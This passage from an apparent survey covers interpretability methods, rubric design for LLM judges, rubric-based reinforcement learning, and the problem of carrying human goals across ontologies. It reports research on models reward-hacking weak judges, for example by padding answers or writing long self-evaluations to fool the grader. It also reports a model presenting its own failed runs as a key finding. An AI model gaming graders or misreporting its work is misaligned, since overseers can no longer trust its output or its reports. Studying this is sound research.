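One reply is to restrict the maps anyway. In the largest of the language models, linear maps matched the algorithm better as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect even before training. Another, more practical argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information in linear form, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal justification. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned some of the task.

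The evidence on how networks encode concepts is mixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point to growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved, low-dimensional shapes instead of separate directions. Linear methods can still help with some of these shapes. If a concept forms a circle, a linear map can find the plane that contains it, but no single direction in that plane gives the position around the circle.

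Another reply is to require that a match hold for new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different sets of names for training and testing, their flexible translation failed. A lookup table built without the name Juana has no entry for it, whereas an algorithm that tracks the order of names should work for any names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard make generalisation central to their reply. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some translation makes the two agree, because a researcher can then control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that good explanations also predict what a system will do in untested situations. If a child can use the obvious algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. They cite similar evidence from language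 models, where researchers who had located a variable with linear maps could predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as the use of a different currency in a question about whether a price falls in a given range.

This is the most convincing reply, because researchers can test it without first knowing how networks encode concepts. It doesn't settle everything, though. Many of the flexible translations worked on new examples of the same kind, so the result depends on how different the test inputs are. The explanations of the network that adds in one step also all generalise perfectly, because they are all true of it.

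One can also accept several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An engineer who only needs to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

A researcher can test whether two networks work in the same way without describing how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) change the parts of one network that don't affect its behaviour on a task, which gives a variant with the same explanation. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to the variant's than to a second network's. The score is near 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, which means the two networks probably share an explanation, and 0 if the variant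 is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks from six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined sorting and counting averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflected broader similarities between algorithms. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them.

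This avoids having to choose a description, but it still makes some of the assumptions behind one. The measure of similarity is linear. Sun and Toneva also made variants of the language models using circuits that other researchers had found, and Méloux and colleagues showed that such circuits may not be unique.

### Known and unknown concepts

The methods described so far start from a concept that a person already has, such as a subtotal or the order of two names. A sparse autoencoder produces latents first, and people then try to work out what each one means. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this makes sparse autoencoders good at finding unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones.

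Two large evaluations tested autoencoders on known concepts. One covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's latents did no better than simple classifiers that used the network's activations directly, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. In the other evaluation, which used 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also both better than the autoencoder at making a model include a given concept in its answers.

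The result for detection is to be expected, because an autoencoder calculates its latents from the activations. The latents can't contain information that the activations lack, and some is usually lost. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept therefore has little reason to use the latents. However, Peng, Movva and colleagues note that results for known concepts have been improving, especially when one takes cost into account.

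A classifier for one concept, such as basketball players, doesn't help someone who doesn't know which concepts to look for. Researchers have used autoencoders to look for concepts that predict whether people will click on a headline, or whether a speech in Congress came from a Republican or a Democrat. One latent they found in the speeches represented criticism of Congress for failing to act. Researchers have used similar methods to find out which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of poetry.

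"Unknown" here means only that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer her question. She may already know the concept itself well, such as surprise, which was found to predict clicks. Peng, Movva and colleagues also define a concept by its description in ordinary language, so their argument has little bearing on concepts that people can't describe.

Not everyone thinks this is enough to justify the method. In an exchange that Sam Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, another researcher pointed out that the original hopes were much higher, since autoencoders were supposed to find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break down a network's activity completely. Autoencoders still look promising for finding unknown concepts, but that is a weaker claim. Marks disagreed about how much the classification experiments show, because he doubted they test whether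 latents represent concepts crisply.

The concepts an autoencoder discovers also depend on human choices. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of autoencoder tends to detect only some of a network's concepts, depending on the assumptions in its design. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) introduces SpaDE, an autoencoder that allows for concepts that no straight boundary separates, and it found concepts that other types missed. Dictionary size also affects which latents appear, so the absence of a "deception" latent doesn't show that a network has no such concept.

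The two approaches work well in sequence. An auditor can use an autoencoder to find something she hadn't thought of, such as an irrelevant detail that might be changing a model's medical advice. Once she can name it, she can collect examples, train a simple classifier to detect it, and use interchange interventions to check whether it affects the advice.

### Translating activity into text

A newer approach is to ask a language model what a network's activity means. In December 2025, Anthropic researchers described *activation oracles*. These are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research.

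A text description of a network's state is very coarse. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 312 bits, while a layer with 4,096 activations, stored at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits. Many different states must therefore share the same description. This is often what we want, just as "broken" is usually a better description of a vase than a list of shard positions. But it is a problem if states with the same description lead to different behaviour. For example, "the model is thinking about the user's password" might describe both a model that plans to protect the password and one that plans to leak it.

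Descriptions can also leave out what the activity does. A common practice is to have a language model label a latent, then test whether the label predicts when the latent is active. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that a good score shows a correlation, but not that the latent affects the network's behaviour. They add that such scores can be high even for random structure. In their example, activity in some layer may predict that a model will refuse a request without causing the refusal. Showing that the activity causes the refusal requires an intervention, and even a successful one may not work on new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

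Several labels may also fit equally well. If every complaint in the test data is about late deliveries, "complaint" will predict a latent's activity as well as "late delivery" does. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. To tell the two labels apart, a researcher needs texts in which people complain about something else or mention a late delivery without complaining.

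People may have no word for some of what a network represents. A translator that has to answer in ordinary language will then give the nearest familiar phrase, and the reader won't know that anything is missing. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to invent new words. They also cite evidence that concepts from a network can improve the play of chess grandmasters, so people can use concepts they didn't come up with.

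A description can also err in the opposite way, by including something the network doesn't represent. A language model that translates activations is a much more flexible map than a rotation, so Sutter and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. If the activations reveal the prompt, a capable translator could infer what a model would plausibly be thinking and report that, whether or not the network had computed it.

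Interchange interventions could help detect this. Suppose the translator reports that a model suspects a test in one conversation but not in another. A researcher could copy the relevant activity from the first conversation into the second and check whether the model starts to behave as it does when it suspects a test. If the translator's description changes but the model's behavior doesn't, the translator may be reporting something that the model doesn't use. The researcher could also run the translator on an untrained network. Any fluent account of that network's suspicions would have to come from the translator.

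## How finely to divide an evaluation rubric

Anyone who grades a chatbot's answers has to decide which differences between them should affect the grade. Graders often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that usually carry points. The grader may be a person or a language model, and researchers call a language model in this role a *judge*.

### Four kinds of rubric

The simplest option is a single overall score, such as 7 out of 10, with no criteria. A grader can also apply the same few criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, to every question. More specific criteria may apply only to a group of questions, such as those about medical emergencies, or to a single question. Suppose a woman writes that she is in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. One criterion for her question alone is that the answer tells her to raise her hips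 if the umbilical cord comes out before the baby.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutional principles and question-specific rubrics as the same kind of object, except that the principles are chosen before seeing the question and the rubrics after. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubrics by how they score an answer. *Analytic* rubrics score several aspects separately, often on a scale, while *atomic* rubrics contain only yes-or-no criteria. Criteria can also carry negative points, as in the grading framework *Autorubric* (2026), so a rubric can penalise harmful advice.

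A list of k yes-or-no criteria sorts answers into at most 2ᵏ groups, but adding up the points merges many of these groups. Two criteria worth one point each allow four patterns of verdicts but only three totals. Whoever writes a rubric therefore chooses a level of description both when deciding what to check and when deciding how to combine the results.

### Broad and specific criteria on medical questions

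Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared all four kinds on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Judges from the Qwen family, in several sizes, scored a good and a bad answer to each question in four ways:

- with no rubric
- with five criteria for every question (accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and following instructions)
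- with criteria from a set of 37, each shared by many questions
- with the physicians' criteria for that question.

The question-specific criteria were consistently the best at picking out the good answer, though the 37 shared criteria also did better than no rubric. Judges often decided that both answers met the coarser criteria, which led to many ties. If each of five criteria is worth one point, there are only six possible totals, and two fluent answers about childbirth may well meet all five.

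The way Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad answers favours specific criteria, though. The good answers came from physicians. For the bad ones, they gave a language model the question and rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to follow those rubrics. An answer written to follow a rubric about headaches will probably fail a criterion about umbilical cords, but it may still seem complete and well written. A harder test would use bad answers that cover the right topics but get a dose wrong or make the most urgent advice hard to find.

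Question-specific rubrics also take a lot of expert time to write. Dhole and Agichtein asked a 14-billion-parameter model to write them instead, then compared how answers scored under its rubrics and under the physicians'. The rank correlation was only 0.43 when the model had no examples, and rose to 0.55 when it first saw the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions.

One of the rubrics written without examples mistakenly subtracts points for good behaviour. Of its ten criteria for the woman in labour, five carry positive points, which add up to 17. The other five carry negative points, which add up to −17, but they all describe things a good answer does, such as not playing down the urgency. A judge that applies the rubric literally will therefore give zero to an answer that does everything right. Mistakes like this may explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.04 under these rubrics,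 compared with 0.37 under the physicians' own.

A detailed rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues report that carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent.

### What splitting a criterion does

Suppose a rubric gives one point for accuracy and one for clarity. An accurate but unclear answer and a clear but inaccurate one each get half the points. If the rubric's author then replaces "clear" with three one-point criteria: short sentences, no jargon, and the main advice first, the accurate answer's score falls to 1/4 and the clear answer's rises to 3/4, even though the author values clarity no more than before.

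With k clarity criteria, the scores are 1/(k + 1) and k/(k + 1). Relative reachability behaved the same way when the designer recorded more arrangements of the shards, because it also counted items on a list she could lengthen at will.

If each clarity criterion is worth a third of a point, the two answers tie again. But this reweighting doesn't restore the original rubric, because an answer can now earn part of the point for clarity. The original rubric, as assumed in the table, gave that point only to answers that met all three criteria.

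| Answer | One criterion for clarity | Three, worth 1 point each | Three, worth 1/3 point each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, meets no clarity criteria | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Inaccurate, meets all three | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Accurate, meets two of the three | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

Partial credit can reverse the ranking of two chatbots even after reweighting. Suppose one chatbot meets two of the three clarity criteria in every answer, while another meets all three in half of its answers and none in the rest. Their average clarity scores are 0 and 1/2 under the original rubric, but 2/3 and 1/2 under the reweighted one. Which ranking is better depends on whether a partly clear answer is useful to the reader. The reweighted rubric is also still a sum, so a wrong answer can still make up points by being clear.

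Sometimes an author repeats an idea because it is important. In the physicians' rubric for the woman in labour, four criteria about getting her to a hospital or other help account for 37 of the 75 positive points, and another criterion deducts 10 points for failing to advise this. That emphasis seems right. But Dhole and Agichtein found that rubrics based on similar questions often contained overlapping criteria, such as one that rewards advising a transfer and one that penalises not advising it. The extra weight in those rubrics may be accidental.

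### Whole-task and partial credit

Partial credit can make a failed job look nearly finished. The research group Epoch AI grades models on tasks from its own work by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met that standard on any task.

In an earlier round, the two leading models met 65 per cent of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this average can mislead, because the models may have earned many of those points on the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, because someone still has to find and fix each mistake. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these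 failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

An advantage of requiring an answer to meet every criterion is that splitting a criterion doesn't change the result. For example, if "clear" means short sentences, no jargon and the main advice first, an answer is clear exactly when it meets all three of those criteria.

This assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer has only a 40 per cent chance of passing a 30-criterion rubric. Whole-task credit also hides progress, since a model that goes from meeting a tenth of the criteria to meeting nine tenths still gets zero.

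The result also depends on what counts as one task. The earlier round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The model can make a chart as a separate task, but when the chart is one step in writing an article, it earns nothing unless the rest of the article is good enough too. An employer would naturally treat whatever she could hand over without checking as one task. Partial credit is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which parts of a task still go wrong.

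### Rubrics as rewards

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In the usual method, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge checks each one against the criteria, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. With wₖ for the weight of criterion k, and sₖ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

If all the answers to a question get the same score, training learns nothing from that question, so ties are a problem here too.

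Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on questions with no single checkable answer, and people can see which criteria contributed to the reward. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that checklists of separately verifiable items consistently outperform models that give one overall score.

Training on rubrics can produce large gains. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on separate benchmarks. Its score rose from 61 to 80 on research questions and from 35 to 54 on HealthBench.

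Weaker judges seem to need more precise criteria. Shan and Shao describe an experiment in which a judge with 1.7 billion parameters led to more precise criteria, and to better trained models, than judges with up to 32 billion. This may be because a strong judge can guess what a vague criterion means, so there is less pressure to spell it out. But the judge's ability still matters. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges on the work of research agents, rubrics helped most when the judge was strong enough to apply them reliably.

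In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a model exploits a weak judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they used three frontier models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

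In medicine, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and then lost a quarter of their gain, while they kept rising with the strong judge.

In 36 per cent of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. Splitting such criteria should make this mistake less common. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes a rubric that splits every criterion joined by "and", so that each verdict is a clear pass or fail. But if each part then earns its own points, the model is rewarded for meeting only part of the original criterion, even with a perfect judge. A developer can avoid this by having the judge check each part separately and giving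 the points only if all the parts are met.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can't reward qualities the criteria leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. On medical questions, they preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of prompts with the rubric, but the original model's answers for 78.4 per cent without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

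Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because criteria requiring something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria for whether a statement is true, or whether something is absent, carried only 8.6 per cent. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or bore the reader. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of damage when a proxy omits qualities that compete with the ones it includes. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite earlier experiments, by Yun He and colleagues in 2025, in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

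*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its *appropriateness* fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, also from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

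The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recalculated the reward. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it. Replacing the key advice with the name of another relevant item would therefore raise the reward.

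They then trained the model with several other rewards. One sorted the criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. Their own method also rewrote each group and added a *failure clause*, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that cancels all credit for the group.

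| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The sum did worse than the last three rewards on both measures, even though two of them used the same criteria. A single score from a judge that had read the list did about as well as the most elaborate method. This suggests that much of a detailed rubric's value comes from telling the judge what to look for, and that scoring each item separately may be unnecessary. In science, though, only the rewritten groups made much difference, recovering 7.5 points of appropriateness compared with at most 3.2 for the methods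 that kept the original wording.

Even the best reward recovered less than 40 per cent of the appropriateness that the sum had lost in medicine. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to adding up the groups, which lets a model compensate for failing one group by doing well on another. Their own results make this doubtful, because appropriateness was still only 36.9 when they put all the criteria into a single group and had nothing to add up. That version also produced many ties, which limited what the model could learn, but Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the criteria omit important qualities, probably still accounts for a good part of the remaining loss.

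Training on example answers from the same collection, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as the best rubric reward. A developer who has good example answers may therefore do better in medicine by training on them directly, although this training lowered scores on some tests outside the rubrics, including a medical exam.

### Balancing the criteria

Xia and colleagues found that the number of criteria for each aspect of a response also affects training. They sorted the criteria for chat into five aspects, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total score kept rising during training, but the scores on criteria about conciseness steadily fell. Aspects with many or heavily weighted criteria dominated the reward, so the model could raise its total score by giving up points on the others.

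To correct this, they compared answers on each aspect separately and then weighted the aspects equally. The table shows average scores late in training, including those for a simpler remedy from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which randomly leaves out some criteria each time so that the model can't rely on any one of them.

| Test | Sum of points | Half the criteria left out | Equal weight for each aspect |
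|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Research questions | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| Difficult science questions | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Equal weights helped least in medicine, where the rubrics were already the most balanced. This fits the finding in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that changing the weights didn't prevent the fall in appropriateness. The HealthBench score here also corresponds to coverage, so the small gain doesn't show that the medical advice became more appropriate.

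A typical rubric for one question covered only two to five aspects, and weighting them equally can't make up for the aspects it omits. Xia and colleagues therefore added an overall score from a preference model. They first subtracted the part of that score that the rubric scores already predicted, so that training wouldn't reward the same quality twice. On chat, this worked better than either reward alone or a plain sum of the two.

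However, judges can disagree when they make overall judgments. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different companies compared answers without a rubric. Both preferred the original model in medicine and the trained one in writing, but in science, one judge preferred the original model in 1.2 per cent of pairs and the other in 90.3 per cent. To find out which judge is right, someone would have to decide what makes a science answer good, and probably write that down as criteria.

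## Carrying a goal from one description of the world to another

People write rewards, penalties and rubrics in terms of one ontology. A learning agent may replace that ontology with a better one, and a powerful AI may never have shared ours. In either case, someone has to work out what the original goal means in the AI's ontology.

Carrying a goal over is easy when the new description refines the old one, because each new state lies inside exactly one old state and can inherit its value. An agent that wants the vase intact under description A also knows what it wants under C, because all eight heaps of shards count as "broken". It is harder when the new states don't fit inside the old ones.

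### A corridor that turns out to be longer

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new model of the world in which its original goal may not be well defined. In one of his examples, an agent has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain atoms at all.

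A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and sensor signals are only a proxy for it, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

He instead looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)), or an average of the old states' values if φ spreads s over several of them. To find φ, a program searches for two maps, one in each direction, that allow either model to be used in place of the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model directly. Matching states should also lead to the same observations.

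De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
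| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new right end gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

The answer is less obvious if the goal was to stand on the third of the four squares. Under the same map, new square 4 has a value of 1 and new square 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent goes to square 4. That is correct if the designer wanted the agent next to the right end, but wrong if she wanted it on the third square from the left, perhaps because there is a door there. These were the same goal in the old model. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, which doesn't include why she chose that square.

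De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, it requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, and it needs too much computation for large models. It also produces the best available map even when that map is poor, so an agent could end up pursuing a goal that no longer means anything.

### The pointers problem

An AI that tries to help a person has the same difficulty, because the person's goals are in her ontology and the AI's predictions are in its own. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, sets this out in *The Pointers Problem*. His argument has three main premises:

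1. People value variables in their own models of the world. They care about trees and about other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables, but they aren't the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so "hidden variables" is a safer name here.
2. These hidden variables may not match anything in the AI's model, or anything in the world.
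3. People value the actual state of these things, not their own estimate of it. Someone who wants her friends to be happy doesn't just want to think they are.

The third premise rules out an obvious approach, in which the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and aims for the ones they rank highest. Suppose some of these worlds contain a genocide. The pictures will mostly come from news reports, and people will rank a world low if they notice a mass grave in its pictures. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

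But an AI can't aim for the actual state of a hidden variable unless the variable corresponds to something in the world. If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses its own, the things she values may not be defined.

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't help much, because they would have to predict the consequences using their own models. A premodern thinker's model, for example, might not have included genetic engineering. Watching how people behave doesn't reveal everything they care about either. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers she will never affect, and none of her choices will show it.

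Wentworth is more hopeful that the concept of a tree can carry over from one description of the world to another. The pattern we call "tree" occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about others. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice this too.

### Ghosts

People who want ghosts to be happy, like those in the comment on Turner's essay, are the hard case. An AI that deceived them would satisfy only their estimate of the ghosts' happiness. Learning the truth wouldn't matter much for many of them, since somebody who stops believing in ghosts will usually still want to protect her family.

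It matters more if ghosts are central to how she thinks about right and wrong. Suppose she is honest and works hard only to please the ghosts of her ancestors. The AI could predict how she would react to learning the truth, but she might not trust that reaction herself. If she would fall into despair and stop caring about honesty, she presumably wouldn't want the AI to treat that reaction as showing what she had valued all along. She would want time to think, and perhaps some help. An AI that only looked for the closest match to "happy ghosts" in its own model would miss this.

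One reply to the pointers problem is that human values have already survived large changes in physics. People cared about trees before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they still do, because they never defined trees in terms of particles. Discoveries about what trees are made of hardly change which things are trees, so there is good reason to state goals at a high level.

The reply doesn't help with ghosts, though, because in that case the high-level description itself changes. Depression may be an intermediate case. People often treat it as a single underlying condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI with the more detailed model could still help a depressed person, since "depression" refers to something real. It would need guidance only on people who have some of the problems and not others.

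### Learning from mistaken feedback

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn part of this into mathematics. They treat a person's ontology as a function λ that takes a complete course of events ξ and gives the strength of each feature she cares about. The value of ξ to her is

G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) R_ω,

where the sum runs over the features ω, and R_ω is how much she likes each one. When she gives feedback, however, she has only an observation o, from which she forms beliefs ε_ω(o) about the strengths. Her feedback is therefore Σ ε_ω(o) R_ω. The first formula contains the actual state of the world and the second contains her estimate, but the weights are the same in both.

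If the AI knows what a child believes, it can solve for the weights she gives to a story's features. Suppose she gives a score of 1 to a story with one unit of non-linear storytelling and one unit of moral lessons, and a score of 4 to a story with three units of the first and two of the second. If n is the weight on non-linear storytelling and m is the weight on moral lessons, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. The child likes non-linear stories and dislikes moral lessons, and the AI can now choose stories for her that she hasn't seen.

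The same approach can deal with some mistakes. In another of their examples, a person reviews four pieces of code and doesn't notice a security vulnerability in one of them. Her feedback is then consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so an AI could learn to add them. Showing her a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability she does notice, determines the weight. This works even if she still misses the first vulnerability, as long as the AI knows that she misses it. Lang and Forré proved that feedback determines G whenever every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations she believes she has seen.

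If there are no ghosts, the strength of "happy ghosts" is zero in every course of events, so its weight never affects G, and the AI has no reason to deceive anyone. That seems right for a person with a casual belief in ghosts. But a sum of separate weights can't represent someone whose reasons for honesty depend on ghosts.

This approach needs a list of the features people care about and an accurate model of their beliefs, and nobody has either. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features will do if a linear translation turns it into the human set and reproduces the person's beliefs, and if the feedback still determines G. They suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might be such a set. Whether this works depends on how much the model's concepts have in common with ours.

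### Information relevant at a distance

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that different minds' descriptions of the world have a lot in common. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divides it into three claims: many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same summaries of the physical world, these are mostly the summaries that humans use, and they consist mostly of information that is relevant far away from where it originates.

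His standard example is a gas in a box, which he describes again in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, an observer who was even slightly unsure of the starting conditions can't predict where any molecule will be. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. A superintelligence would have to use the same quantities, because no other information about the starting conditions still helps.

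Wentworth's *telephone theorem* generalises this to any world in which things directly affect only their neighbours. To reach something far away, information about an object has to cross a series of boundaries around it, each enclosing the last, and noise can destroy some of the information at each one. In the limit of a long series, the only information left is what the boundaries conserve almost perfectly. For a water bottle, this might be its position and orientation, which take six numbers to describe, but not the arrangement of its molecules. The theorem concerns the limit, so it doesn't determine what is still relevant at any particular distance.

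The summary an observer needs can also depend on where the observer is. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Observers in the two beams would need different summaries of the same house. Wentworth accepted this and said that the abstraction is then local to the region the signal reaches.

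One argument for the hypothesis comes from how babies learn words. There are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and learning the right one by brute force would take around 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a good idea of which categories are likely to have names. This is strong evidence that babies share some expectations with adults. It is weaker evidence about AI, because babies and adults also have similar brains.

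### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concept must be available to another. Suppose two people photograph a vase from opposite sides. Each photo shows the vase's colour and the scratches on one side, and the scratches on the two sides are unrelated. An agent wants a hidden variable that explains what the photos have in common. Two properties matter:

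- *Mediation*: once you know the variable, neither photo tells you anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the variable from either photo alone.

A *natural latent* is a hidden variable with both properties.

| Hidden variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes |
| Colour and the scratches on the left | Yes | No |
| The scratches on the left | No | No |

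Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the photos, and each explains them with a variable that satisfies mediation. If the first agent's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of the second agent's variable. For example, if the first agent's variable is the colour, the second agent's variable must determine the colour. But if the first agent's variable also includes the scratches, the second agent's variable may not determine all of it, because the second agent may ignore the scratches.

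The guarantee holds because anything you can work out from either photo alone is common to both, and the second agent's variable accounts for everything they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The second agent could use the whole of either photo as its variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, the first agent's variable must be one you can work out from either photo alone.

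The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose somebody flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority on average.

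The assumptions are restrictive. The agents must agree on how to divide the world into parts and on what to predict about them. A natural latent must also exist, which Wentworth and Lorell say isn't always the case. For instance, the heights of a brother and sister are correlated because they have the same parents, but nothing you can work out from either height alone explains the correlation.

Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some function connects the two variables. That function might be very complicated, and Sutter and colleagues' results on flexible translations show how hard it can be to tell whether a translation found a concept or computed it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the second agent uses colour as a separate concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect that the agent often will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation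 and a mind with limited capacity should prefer small variables, but this is an intuition they haven't proved.

### Does the observer choose the summary?

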